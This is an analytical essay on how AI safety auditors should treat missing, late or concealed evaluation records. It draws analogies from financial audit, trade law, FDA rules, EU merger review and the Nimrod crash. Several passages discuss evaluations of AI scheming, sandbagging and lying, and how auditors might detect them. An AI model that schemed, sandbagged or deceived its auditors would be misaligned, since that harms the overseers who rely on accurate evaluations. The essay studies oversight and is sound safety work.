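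A regulator can refuse data without finding the product unsafe. The FDA left the affected generic drugs on the market and had found no sign of safety problems linked to Synapse or Raptim. It changed their rating to "BX", which means the data are insufficient to show that the drug is interchangeable with the brand-name version. Doctors can still prescribe the drug, but the FDA does not recommend that pharmacists substitute it automatically. Manufacturers had 30 days to say whether they would repeat the studies, usually within a year, or withdraw the product.

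A laboratory's own review cannot always make up for missing records. Eurofins, a large testing company, admitted that some analysts at its laboratory in Horsham, Pennsylvania, had recorded microbial test results only in certain circumstances. It reviewed the affected samples and concluded that the results were valid. According to BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins' selective recording that 'compromises' data*, the FDA, which issued a warning letter, was unconvinced because there were no photographs of the test plates and Eurofins had relied on interviews and on records it had admitted were unreliable.

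### Where the three systems agree and disagree

| | Financial audit | Trade law | FDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The auditor cannot get enough evidence, or cannot trust the managers | The company does not supply necessary information in a reasonable period, or impedes the investigation | A pattern or practice of wrongful acts makes data doubtful |
| Narrow response | Qualified opinion | Other facts replace the missing figures | Ordinary review of one application, or refusal of one type of study |
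| Wide response | Disclaimer or resignation | Other facts replace all the company's figures | A pause on all affected applications, or refusal of all a laboratory's data |
| Role of fault | Little for a simple gap; decisive if managers lack integrity | Needed for an adverse inference; carelessness can be enough in the United States | Intent unnecessary; negligence can be enough |
| Recovery | New evidence and another audit | A correction, or complete records at a later review | New studies or applications, reform and inspection |

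All three systems can respond narrowly, and none automatically rejects everything because one record is missing. They widen the sanction for two reasons. The gap may be so large or central that the remaining evidence cannot support a conclusion, as with the retailer's $150 million of stock, or it may be small but show that the source is unreliable. A few false results can therefore lose a laboratory the trust of all its customers, while a flood that destroys many more records need not cast doubt on the surviving ones.

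Regulators and auditors differ on what should replace missing evidence. An auditor doesn't replace it, but warns the reader that it is missing. The FDA usually asks for a new study and can withhold approval in the meantime. A trade authority has to produce a number, normally within a year and at most within 18 months, so it uses other facts even when they are poor. This makes an adverse inference more useful in trade cases than in a financial audit, where the auditor can decline to give an opinion.

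The treatment of bystanders also differs. The Anti-Dumping Agreement is meant to keep one exporter's missing data from raising the duty on others. The FDA makes manufacturers repeat studies even when only the laboratory was dishonest, because it cannot approve a drug on data it does not trust and because the manufacturer chose the laboratory. The agency tries harder to spare patients, leaving drugs on sale and continuing to review essential products.

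Only trade law has a developed test for information that is genuine but late. In a financial audit, evidence that arrives before the auditor signs can usually still supply what was missing, so lateness matters mainly if it leaves too little time for checks or suggests that managers were hiding something. The Application Integrity Policy covers whether data are true and complete, and does not treat lateness as wrongful. A company that submits a sound study late mostly delays its own approval.

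## Excluding the missing records or rejecting the safety case

AI auditors have no equivalent of the six factors a trade authority weighs when information arrives late, and no AI law or auditing standard settles how far a missing record should affect the rest of a safety case. The Illinois act and the EU AI Act cover access and fines, but not how an auditor should treat the remaining evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend an adverse inference after an unjustified refusal, but their passage on refusals does not specify whether it applies to one test or the whole company. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, although that standard does not instruct auditors to assume that missing evidence was unfavorable. They also acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted auditing criteria.

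There are three main positions. On the narrow view, the auditor sets aside only the missing record. On the wide view, it rejects the whole safety case. On the no-exclusion view, it uses every record it can get and leaves punishment to someone else. Most of the arguments are analogies with courts, financial audit and older safety-critical industries.

### The narrow view

The argument for the narrow view has three premises and a conclusion:

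1. Each ground of a safety case has its own evidence, and the missing record belongs to only one ground.
2. A sound test is still sound when the record of another test is missing.
3. A sanction should be in proportion to the failure.
4. The auditor should therefore set aside the missing record and judge the case on everything else.

Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, works in roughly this way. Its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby, call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a safety case about cyberattacks. One claim in that case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and the defeater is a doubt about the speed. The AI developer can refute the doubt, mitigate the problem, or record the doubt as residual. In the last case, the reviewer leaves the speed aside and weighs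 the remaining evidence on whether monitoring detects the attacks at all.

The best argument for this approach is that discarding sound evidence makes an auditor's opinion less accurate and may keep a safe and useful model off the market. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, warns that excessive conservatism can lead "even to the rejection of good systems".

However, the premise that each ground has its own evidence is often false, because one team may have run the tests for several grounds using the same software. The premise about sound tests is true but less useful than it looks, because an auditor cannot observe soundness directly and has to decide whether to believe the file it receives. If it believes the file mainly because the developer seems honest, it has less reason to do so once it learns that the developer hid a different file, even though the test has not changed.

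Penalties should be proportionate to the offence, but an auditor that becomes less confident in ground B is not penalising anyone. Its doubt only has to be justified by the evidence. The narrow view is therefore right when the gap has an innocent cause and the other grounds don't depend on the missing record, but the auditor can't use that view to determine whether those conditions hold.

### The wide view

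The argument for rejecting the whole case starts from the developer's duty to report bad results along with good ones:

1. A safety case is convincing only if the developer has reported all the relevant evidence.
2. The auditor cannot fully check this and has to take the developer's word for some of it.
3. A developer that conceals a record shows that its word is unreliable.
4. The auditor should therefore reject the whole case.

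The premise about complete reporting has good support in safety engineering. *Assurance 2.0* asks developers to search comprehensively for defeaters and to document that search as an essential part of the case. A dangerous fifth run is a defeater for ground A, so a developer that hides it presents an incomplete search as complete. Even honest developers risk confirmation bias, because they are arguing that their own system is safe. One safeguard in *Assurance 2.0* is the countercase, a structured argument that the system is not safe.

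The premise about the developer's word also fits the audits that are feasible now. Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors at AAL-2 assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company "is not actively deceiving them". An auditor that discovers a concealed run can no longer assume that. At AAL-3, the auditor would check much more itself, so the same discovery should weaken its other conclusions less.

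Whether concealment makes the developer's statements unreliable depends on who concealed the record. If an engineer hides a botched test from her managers, her other tests become doubtful. An executive who hides a bad result and then signs a statement that the file is complete casts doubt on everything that relies on such statements. If the company itself discovers and reports the engineer's concealment, its statements on other matters may deserve more trust.

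The conclusion goes too far because some evidence does not depend on trusting the developer. If the auditor ran its own tests on a model it had confirmed was the right one, the discovery does not make the results less reliable. Rejecting the safety case also does not imply that the model is dangerous, just as the FDA can reject a laboratory's data without finding the drug unsafe.

Wide sanctions may discourage record-keeping. A developer that fears losing its whole safety case over one file might log fewer tests, delete transcripts sooner or discuss problems only in person. This is plausible, although there seems to be no study of it among AI developers. If accidental loss leads to the same rejection as concealment, the developer's safest policy is to record as little as possible. If only concealment leads to rejection, a developer can keep full records without extra risk of being sanctioned,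 provided it hands them over. It could still avoid recording a test it expected to fail, so the auditor should also give no credit for tests that the developer did not log.

Total rejection can also encourage further concealment. Once a developer has hidden one record, hiding nine more carries no further penalty. A company that discovers that an employee hid a run also has a strong reason not to report it. Both problems are smaller if a developer that reports the concealment and lets the auditor recheck its work can keep the parts of the case that pass.

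### The no-exclusion view

An auditor can also refuse to exclude anything. The argument is:

1. An auditor's opinion should reflect all the evidence available when it signs.
2. An unfavourable record counts whenever it arrives, because a developer has little reason to invent one.
3. A late favourable record counts only once the auditor has checked it, because the developer had time and a motive to alter it.
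4. Any punishment for lateness is a separate matter and leaves the evidence as it is.

This stops a developer from hiding a bad run by sending it late. It also gives the auditor a definite task when a clean transcript arrives on day 24. The auditor can compare the transcript with computing logs, repeat the run, or check the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. If the developer had given the auditor the hash on the day of the test, the auditor could confirm within minutes that the transcript had not been altered since. A matching hash would not show that the developer had tested the right model, or that the file was accurate when the developer made the hash.

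A developer might object that this treats good and bad results unequally, since bad results can also be wrong, for example when a badly written scoring rule marks a harmless answer as dangerous. The objection is fair if the auditor treats a bad run as conclusive, but weaker if the auditor treats it as a defeater that the developer may answer, because the developer has the files it needs.

Deterrence is more of a problem, because a developer may have little reason to hurry if the auditor accepts late records. The developer loses credit for a clean run that arrives too late for the auditor to check, but that is a mild consequence. A separate penalty requires someone who can impose it, and in a voluntary audit there is usually nobody. Auditors should not use a harsh opinion as the penalty, even when no other is available, because a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe could not tell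 whether the opinion reflected a danger or a missed deadline.

The no-exclusion view is the best of the three when a record arrives. It doesn't cover how much of grounds B and C to believe when a record never arrives, or when the auditor learns why it was late. To decide that, the auditor needs to know how the parts of the safety case depend on one another.

### Tracing what depends on the missing record

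The auditor can go through the safety case claim by claim and ask three questions about each:

- **The argument:** Does the claim use the missing record, either directly or through another claim?
- **Shared sources:** Does its evidence come from the same team, software or data as the missing record?
- **The developer's word:** Does the claim rest on a statement by the developer that the auditor has not checked?

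How many of the three questions the auditor has to answer depends on the cause of the gap. If the delay was innocent, the auditor has to answer only the first. If a shared system failed, it has to answer the first two, and if records were deliberately concealed, it has to answer all three. If the auditor doesn't yet know the cause, it can work through all three and narrow its doubts as the developer provides a verifiable explanation.

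*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar exercise. The case addressed whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Two of the six reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the defeaters for every element, and criticised each other's lists. The team marked the defeaters on the argument itself to show which claims were in doubt.

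DeepMind argues that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm in this way, so showing that Gemini lacked either ability would be enough. If the records of the stealth tests went missing, the tests of situational awareness could still support the conclusion. But this works only if a model needs both abilities, and the reviewers found that claim poorly supported. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems with no stealth involved.

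A backup is also worth much less if it shares a weakness with the claim it supports. Suppose, with invented figures, that grounds A, B and C each have a 10% chance of being false, and that the model is unsafe only if all three are. If the chances are independent, the model has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. But suppose half of each 10% comes from a single fault in a shared testing system, which would have hidden failures in all three grounds. The chance that all three are false is then about 5%, or 50 times as high, even though each ground still has a 10% chance of being false.

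Deciding which claims rest on the developer's word takes more judgment. Typical statements are that the five runs are all the runs, that the model under test is the one the developer will release, and that nobody edited the transcripts. For each one, the auditor should ask how it would find out if the statement were false. If it couldn't, it should list the claim as resting on the developer's word.

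The DeepMind reviewers spent about four person-months in total on this kind of review, while the auditor in the invented example has 28 days. The auditor would therefore need to map the dependencies at the start, before it knows which record will be missing. It can answer much of the first question from a clear safety case, whose structure shows which claims support which. The developer supplies much of the information about teams and software, so after a deliberate concealment the auditor should not assume that two grounds are independent without checking.

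When the reviewers could not get a document, they recorded the gap and often made their own assessment. For instance, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted a definition that included losses above $1 billion or 100–1,000 deaths from a single incident. An auditor can also supply a missing definition or risk analysis, but it cannot work out what happened in the fifth run.

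### Three versions of the late fifth run

In the invented example, Ground A still rests on five test runs. Ground B, that the safeguards resist misuse, rests on records of the developer's 200 attempts to get around them, made with the same testing software as the five runs. Ground C, that monitoring would catch whatever gets through, rests on an exercise that the auditor watched and that ran on a separate system. The three grounds back one another up as long as the tests behind B and C are strong enough for a dangerous model.

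In the innocent version, a storage fault delays the transcript until day 24. Error logs confirm the fault, which affected no other records, and the run turns out to be clean. Only ground A uses the transcript, so grounds B and C are unaffected. Ground A rests on five runs if the auditor can check the transcript before day 28, and on four otherwise. Either way, the auditor has no reason to reject the case.

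If the delayed run showed that the model could do serious harm, ground A would fail even though nobody had done anything wrong. The records for B would still be credible, but the auditor would have to ask whether 200 attempts were enough for such a model.

In the shared-fault version, engineers looking for the fifth transcript discover that the testing software sometimes scores a crashed attempt as a clean one. The developer is honest about this, but any of the other four runs might also have crashed, and so might some of the 200 attempts behind ground B. The auditor can read all five transcripts for ground A and check a random sample of the attempts for ground B. If 10 of the 200 attempts had been wrongly scored, a sample of 60 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Ground C used a different system, so the fault gives no reason to doubt it.

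In the concealment version, internal messages show that a manager withheld the transcript because the model had crossed the danger threshold. Ground A is therefore false. The records for ground B may be genuine, but the developer chose which attempts to disclose, and the auditor now has reason to suspect there were others. The auditor should not accept B until it has checked the list of attempts against computing logs or repeated enough of them. It can still rely on the evidence for ground C because it watched that exercise directly. But C was meant to catch what got past tested safeguards on a harmless model, so it cannot support the safety case alone.

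| Version | Ground A | Ground B | Ground C | Whole case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent delay, clean run | Stands, on five runs or four | Stands | Stands | Stands, with the delay noted |
| Fault in shared software | On hold until the auditor has read all five transcripts | On hold until the auditor has checked a sample | Stands | On hold until the auditor has finished both checks |
| Deliberate concealment of a dangerous run | False | On hold until the auditor has verified that the list is complete | Evidence stands, but may be too weak for a dangerous model | Rejected in its present form |

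In the concealment version, the outcome is much the same as under the wide view, because the auditor rejects the case as the developer presented it. But the auditor keeps the sound evidence for C, and the developer can learn from the opinion what it has to prove again. In the shared-fault version, an auditor taking the narrow view would have missed the problem with ground B because it would have looked only for a late file.

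### When ground A carries the argument alone

Suppose instead that the developer plans to publish the model for anyone to download. Users could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not monitor what they did with it. Grounds B and C would then offer almost no protection, and the safety case would depend on the claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

In this situation, the auditor cannot be more confident in the whole case than in ground A. After an innocent delay, a fifth run that the auditor has had time to check would still restore the case. If the run never arrived, the release would rest on four clean runs. A qualified opinion would make little sense, because it would call the model safe while excluding the only reason to think so. A fault in the testing software would leave the case without support until the auditor had rechecked the runs, and a concealed dangerous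 run would refute it. The narrow and wide views would then lead to the same result, because the case has no other ground for the auditor to endorse once it rejects A.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about a safety case that builds on DeepMind's. The paper lists the known defeaters and notes that many would be fatal to an argument based on inability alone. They do less damage to the new case, which relies heavily on control mechanisms and other safeguards. But those safeguards have their own defeaters, including an unresolved worry that an AI may act faster than human overseers can respond. A developer therefore cannot make up for a weak ground A just by pointing to other grounds, which the auditor must also test.

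### The Nimrod Review

The loss of a British military aircraft is a harder case, because the developer of the safety case, its customer and the independent adviser all failed. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a hot air duct had ignited leaked fuel, and that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

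BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included H73, the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer, a Ministry of Defence team, the misleading impression that it had properly completed the work. According to the Review, BAE "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. QinetiQ, the defence technology company acting as independent adviser, sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and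 afterwards wrongly classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave was more certain about what ignited the fuel than about where it came from, but either way BAE had not properly assessed the hazard.

An aircraft is not safe if the manufacturer has dealt with only most of the ways it can catch fire, so it would have been a mistake in 2004 to set aside the open hazards and rely on the rest, as someone applying the narrow view might have done. The safety claim needed an answer to every catastrophic hazard, so H73 alone would have been enough to defeat it, whatever percentage of hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained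 that military safety cases gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, which is a good reason not to judge a gap by counting records.

The wide view would also have been right about the work BAE did complete. The Review found that work "riddled with errors of fact, analysis and risk categorisation", so an auditor that distrusted BAE's other assessments after learning of the concealment would have found real mistakes. But distrusting only BAE would not have fixed the problem, because its customer and QinetiQ did not properly read the reports they had. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls this kind of exercise, in which a safety case serves as a rubber stamp, "paper safety".

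The Nimrod case has limits as a guide to AI audits. BAE had left analysis unfinished and misled its customer about how much remained, which is different from hiding a test result. The case is also well known because the aircraft crashed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often open hazards turn out to be harmless.

Haddon-Cave did not want people to become afraid of recording problems. His recommendations included a "Reporting Culture" and a "Just Culture", safety specialists' terms for workplaces where people report errors freely and are not punished for honest mistakes. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would focus on managing risk and stop assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator set up after the Review.

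Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but he did not want to ground the remaining Nimrods. A coroner had recommended grounding them until the Royal Air Force made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and by then the air force had taken many other precautions. An AI auditor could similarly reject a safety case without concluding that the developer must switch off a model already in use, if other precautions adequately control the danger.

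## Remedies for delay, and the procedure for imposing them

An auditor can respond to a late record without rejecting any part of the safety case. It can simply take more time, or it can press for the developer to hold back the model, which an auditor can rarely order by itself. Leaving fines aside, the main remedies are, in rough order of severity:

| Remedy | In the invented example | Who can impose it |
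| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer audit | The auditor takes 14 more days | The auditor, if its contract allows it; otherwise the developer has to agree |
| Costs | The developer pays for the extra work | A court or arbitrator, under a clause in the contract |
| Fresh tests | The auditor repeats the test behind ground A | The auditor, if it can run the right version of the model |
| Published note | The auditor reports that the fifth run arrived 14 days late | The auditor, if it controls what it publishes |
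| Limited opinion | The auditor endorses only what the other evidence supports | The auditor |
| Withdrawal | The auditor resigns, or retracts an opinion it has already given | The auditor, subject to its contract |
| Notice to a regulator | The auditor tells a body that can demand the record | The auditor, if its confidentiality terms allow it |
| Hold on release | The model stays off the market until the auditor has finished | The developer, or a regulator or court with the legal power |

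The order is only rough, since a confidential notice to a regulator may hurt a developer less than its auditor's public resignation.

An auditor can extend the audit or repeat the test without deciding who was to blame for the delay, because it needs time to read the fifth run whether a storage fault or a manager held it up. Blame does matter when charging costs, because it would be harsh to charge a developer for a delay it could not have prevented. The charge should also cover only the work that the delay caused, as in *Goodyear v. Haeger*. If the audit costs $480,000 over 24 days, or $20,000 a day, keeping the whole team for 14 more days would cost $280,000. But if only a quarter of the team has to stay, the developer should pay $70,000.

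A hold on release makes several of the other remedies stronger. A developer can agree to a hold in the audit contract by promising not to release the model before the auditor gives its opinion. Without that promise, an auditor usually has to persuade a regulator to impose a hold, and the regulator needs legal grounds of its own.

### The dates in the invented example

The evaluation records are due on day 10. If the auditor needs 14 days to review them, it will give its opinion on day 24, four days before the planned release on day 28. But the fifth run doesn't arrive until day 24. If the auditor then takes a full 14 days, it will give its opinion on day 38, and a developer that waits for it has to postpone the release by at least 10 days. If the developer also needs four days to act on the findings, the postponement is 14 days.

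The auditor may not need that long, because it has had all the other records since day 10 and might take only three days to read one more transcript. But if the transcript shows dangerous behaviour, the auditor also has to reconsider whether the safeguards and monitoring in grounds B and C are strong enough, and even 14 days could be too short.

| Rule | Opinion | Earliest release if the developer waits for the opinion |
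| --- | --- | --- |
| No extension | Day 24, with almost no time to read the fifth run | Day 28 |
| Three days for the late transcript | Day 27 | Day 28 |
| A full 14-day review from the date of arrival | Day 38 | Day 38 |
| A 14-day wait as a penalty, then a full review | Day 52 | Day 52 |

A postponed release can cost a developer more than a fine. If a delayed launch costs $5 million a week, as assumed earlier, a 10-day delay would cost about $7 million, seven times Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation. Unlike a fixed fine, the cost of a delay also rises with the value of the model.

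A longer audit burdens the developer only if it has to wait for the opinion before releasing the model. If it can release the model on day 28 regardless, the opinion appears 10 days after the public starts using it. If the model is already in use, as it may be during an annual audit, the developer could welcome an extension that postpones an unfavourable opinion. The auditor should then publish what it can conclude so far on the original date, and state which record it is waiting for.

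### Stopping the clock in merger review

European merger law has a similar problem with deadlines. Companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission and generally may not complete it until the Commission approves. Under the EU merger regulation (2004), the Commission normally has 25 working days for a first review and another 90 if it opens an in-depth investigation. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. If the clock kept running while the Commission waited for documents, a company could win approval by stalling.

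To prevent this, the Commission can suspend its merger review period. It usually starts with a simple request for information. If a merging company misses the deadline, the Commission issues a formal decision requiring the information. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), the suspension then applies retroactively from the missed deadline until the Commission receives complete and correct information. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers, shows that the practice is still in use.

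A suspension of deadlines can last for months. While reviewing a takeover by the software company Oracle, the European Commission asked Oracle for more information on April 7, 2004, and got no reply. It suspended its deadlines from April 14, and they resumed on October 7.

In *Are all mergers equally delay-averse?*, Ormosi (2009) studied 198 mergers from 1999 to 2008 in which the Commission had intervened. The Commission suspended its review of 39 of them, about one in five, although the law describes suspension as exceptional. The median suspension lasted 32 working days and the longest 193. The sample excludes the many mergers the Commission approved without intervening, so it does not show how common suspensions were overall.

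Ormosi argues that some of the companies withheld information on purpose. A company that expected objections could use a suspension to prepare concessions and so avoid an in-depth investigation. Suspensions did last longer in the first phase, averaging 55 working days compared with 37 in the second, which fits his explanation but does not prove intent. He also thought this kind of delay might benefit society by avoiding a longer investigation. An AI developer could similarly use a suspension to fix a dangerous model. That would be good if the developer told the auditor about the fix, but the auditor would then need new test records for the changed model.

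Merger law also restrains the Commission, which must check within a reasonable time whether the data it already has make the missing information unnecessary. If they do, it can tell the companies so, and the clock restarts. AI audits need a similar rule, because an auditor that has fallen behind, or that charges by the day, has its own reasons to keep the clock stopped.

Merger review differs from AI auditing in two ways that limit the analogy. In merger review, the clock generally stops only when one of the merging companies is responsible for the missing information, but an AI auditor needs time to read a late record even if nobody is at fault. A stopped clock also delays the merging companies because they cannot close the deal until the review ends, while most AI developers can release a model without an auditor's approval.

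The Commission can also revoke an approval based on incorrect information for which one of the companies was responsible, and then decide again without the usual time limits. Similarly, an auditor that discovered a hidden run after day 28 could retract its opinion. This would warn people relying on the opinion, but it would not recover copies of a model that users had already downloaded.

### Food studies and drug inspections

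Stopping the clock restores the authority's lost time but does not punish the delay. EU food law goes further. Companies seeking approval for certain products, such as new food additives, must notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of each supporting study without delay, giving its title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must send the same kind of notice, so EFSA can check the company's list against the laboratory's.

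Suppose a company notifies ten studies but includes only nine in its application. Unless it has a valid justification, the application is invalid. The company can apply again with all ten, but the Authority will not start its assessment until six months after receiving them. If the Authority discovers the missing study only during its assessment, it suspends its deadline until six months after all the data arrive. A company that uses a study without having notified it also faces a six-month wait after it gives notice.

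In an AI audit, such notices would help most with selective sampling. If a developer had to register its test plan before the first run, and its compute provider separately reported the jobs that ran, an auditor could see that five clean runs came from a series of ten. The six-month wait is harder to justify for AI because a frontier model may lose much of its commercial value in that time, which would make the wait a far heavier penalty than it is for most foods. A wait as long as the delay, as in the 52-day version of the example, would be more proportionate.

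The US rule on drug inspections is harsher still. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the owner or operator of the place where it is made delays, denies or limits an inspection. The rule comes from a 2012 law, according to the FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024). The FDA need not find anything wrong with the drug itself, and federal law prohibits companies from shipping adulterated drugs across state lines.

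A rule this broad needs a definition of delay. The FDA published guidance in 2014 on what conduct counts as delay, and replaced it in June 2024 with a version that also covers medical devices (Justia). The new version describes "actions, inactions, and circumstances", so a company can break the rule by failing to act. Bioprocess Online (2024), a trade publication, warns manufacturers that stalling an inspector may therefore have worse consequences than annoying the agency.

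The inspection rule addresses delays that pausing the review clock cannot prevent. Many inspected factories already make drugs that are on sale, so their owners lose nothing if the inspection takes longer, and they may use the time to clean up. A threat to their sales gives them a reason to let inspectors in. A regulator could use a similar rule for AI models already in use, especially when it needs to see computing logs before anyone can alter them.

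The rule would be a poor fit for the late fifth run. If the run turned out to be clean, the auditor would fail a model whose complete records supported the developer's claim. An auditor also cannot make a model illegal to sell. At most, it could state that it will not endorse a model while the developer blocks access.

### Whether new tests can replace missing records

An auditor that can run the model can start repeating the test on day 11 instead of waiting for the data. Similarly, EU food law lets the European Commission, in exceptional cases, ask the European Food Safety Authority to commission its own studies to verify disputed evidence.

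The auditor needs more new runs when the dangerous behaviour is rarer. In the earlier calculations, a dangerous model crossed the threshold in 30% of runs, so nine new runs would have about a 96% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. If it did so in only 5% of runs, the auditor would need 59 runs for a 95% chance, and ten runs would miss the behaviour about 60% of the time. A hidden transcript of a rare failure is therefore hard to replace, although the auditor cannot know in advance that the failure is rare.

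New tests cannot reproduce everything in a record. They may show what the model does now, but not what it did during training, what its developers discussed, or whether someone hid an earlier result. To run them, the auditor also needs the same version of the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the agents, so the transcripts were irreplaceable.

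Goyal and colleagues ran experiments in which neural networks acted as auditors. The results help show when more queries and more computing power (a larger auditing network) can make up for limited access to a model. The experiments covered two tasks with small classifiers and one on lie detection in large language models.

| Task | Models tested | Could data and computing power replace access? |
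| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups on average | 1,650 small classifiers | Largely |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | No |
| Tell a language model's lies from its honest replies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Only partly, except for Mistral |

The number after each language model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Anyone can download these four models, so the researchers could examine their internals without a developer's permission.

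In the fairness task, larger auditing networks reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries also helped considerably once the network was moderately large. This makes sense because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate those averages by collecting more outputs.

The manipulation task was harder because the researchers chose plausible false responses. An auditing network that saw only the model's final predictions scored about 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no matter how many queries it had or how large it was. Giving it the raw score behind each prediction raised the average result by 0.08. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing.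 Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

The lie-detection task used transcripts in which a language model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditing network received the question and the reply but not those instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers, it scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Thirty times as much data was therefore slightly less useful than access to one layer. Access to more layers helped very little for most of the models.

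These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer than it normally would, the networks for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, possibly because the networks had learned the details of one kind too closely.

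By analogy, the results suggest that for the fifth run, an auditor that runs the model itself can estimate the rate of visibly dangerous behaviour without the developer's transcript. If the auditor suspects sandbagging, it may need to see the model's internals as well as more transcripts.

The experiments do not test this directly. They varied access to a model, not to a developer's files, though the paper suggests extending the method to internal documentation, logs and the length of an audit. The researchers also used the right answers to train the auditing networks, which a real auditor usually could not do. The paper's charts show the best of 64 attempts for each combination, so they somewhat overstate the networks' typical performance. A better-designed auditing method might still outperform them all.

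### A fair procedure

A developer should know what it has to produce, what will happen if it does not, and how to object. EU merger law has most of these elements. When the Commission formally requires information, it must state the information it wants, the purpose, the legal basis, the deadline and the possible penalties. It must also tell the company that the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision. Before prohibiting a merger, it has to send its objections in writing and allow time for a reply, though it may ignore comments that arrive late.

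The EU food law rules on confidential information are a useful model for reviewing such decisions. If the food authority intends to publish something that a company wants to keep secret, it must first explain its reasons in writing and give the company two weeks to respond. After the decision, the company has another two weeks to ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority must answer within three weeks. Different people must handle the second decision, and the company can still go to court afterwards.

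An AI audit needs a faster version. For the fifth run, it could work like this:

1. **Day 0:** The auditor requests the records in writing, sets the deadline of day 10 and describes the possible remedies.
2. **Day 11:** It notifies the developer that the fifth run is missing, proposes a remedy and asks for an explanation by day 14.
3. **Day 14:** The developer explains the delay, produces the record or offers a substitute, such as a supervised repeat of the test.
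4. **Day 15:** The auditor decides on a remedy and gives its reasons in writing.
5. **Day 16:** The developer may ask for a review by someone who took no part in the audit.
6. **Day 20:** The reviewer gives a decision.

This would settle the dispute four days before the transcript arrives and eight days before the planned release. If the transcript shows that the facts were different, the auditor can revise the remedy.

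The reviewer could be an arbitrator both sides named in the contract, or a regulator where the law provides for one. The reviewer should decide whether the request was proper, whether the developer had a good excuse, and whether an extension or an award of costs was reasonable. It should not be able to order the auditor to give a favourable opinion, because that opinion would not be the auditor's own.

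During a review, only sanctions that are easy to reverse should take effect. When a food company asks the authority to reconsider, the authority must hold off publishing, since it cannot make information secret again. An AI auditor should likewise wait a few days before publishing a note that blames the developer. The auditor can extend the audit immediately, because it can undo the extension if the developer wins. If the contract makes the release depend on the audit opinion, the developer should not be able to release the model just by asking for a review, because a four-day delay is easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

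Even when both sides behave well, following all six steps for every late file would take up much of a short audit, and most late files will not matter. The parties could agree on a few days' grace for minor records and use the full procedure only when a missing record could change the auditor's conclusion.

### The effect on voluntary cooperation

The strongest reason for mild remedies is that most developers can still refuse an audit. Wijk and colleagues explain, in a footnote about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They were writing about the effect of their report, not about formal sanctions, but a developer that fears an awkward report would probably fear penalties too.

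Harsh remedies could leave auditors with less data overall if they drive away even one developer in eight. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight developers accept audits under mild remedies and each hands over 90% of its records. Under harsh remedies, one developer leaves and the other seven each hand over 99%. Auditors would receive the equivalent of 7.2 complete sets of records under the mild remedies and about 6.9 under the harsh ones.

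The calculation treats all records as equally valuable, which favours the mild rules. If developers mostly withhold their worst results, the missing 10% could include nearly all the evidence of danger. Seven audits that include those results may protect the public better than eight that omit them. No study seems to have measured how many AI developers would leave, or how much more the others would disclose.

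The Hugging Face investigation is some evidence that mild pressure can work. After the investigators noted the gaps in a report to OpenAI, the company provided the fuller set of transcripts without any threat of a penalty. But this is only one case, and it happened during a public crisis, when OpenAI had an unusually strong interest in a credible report.

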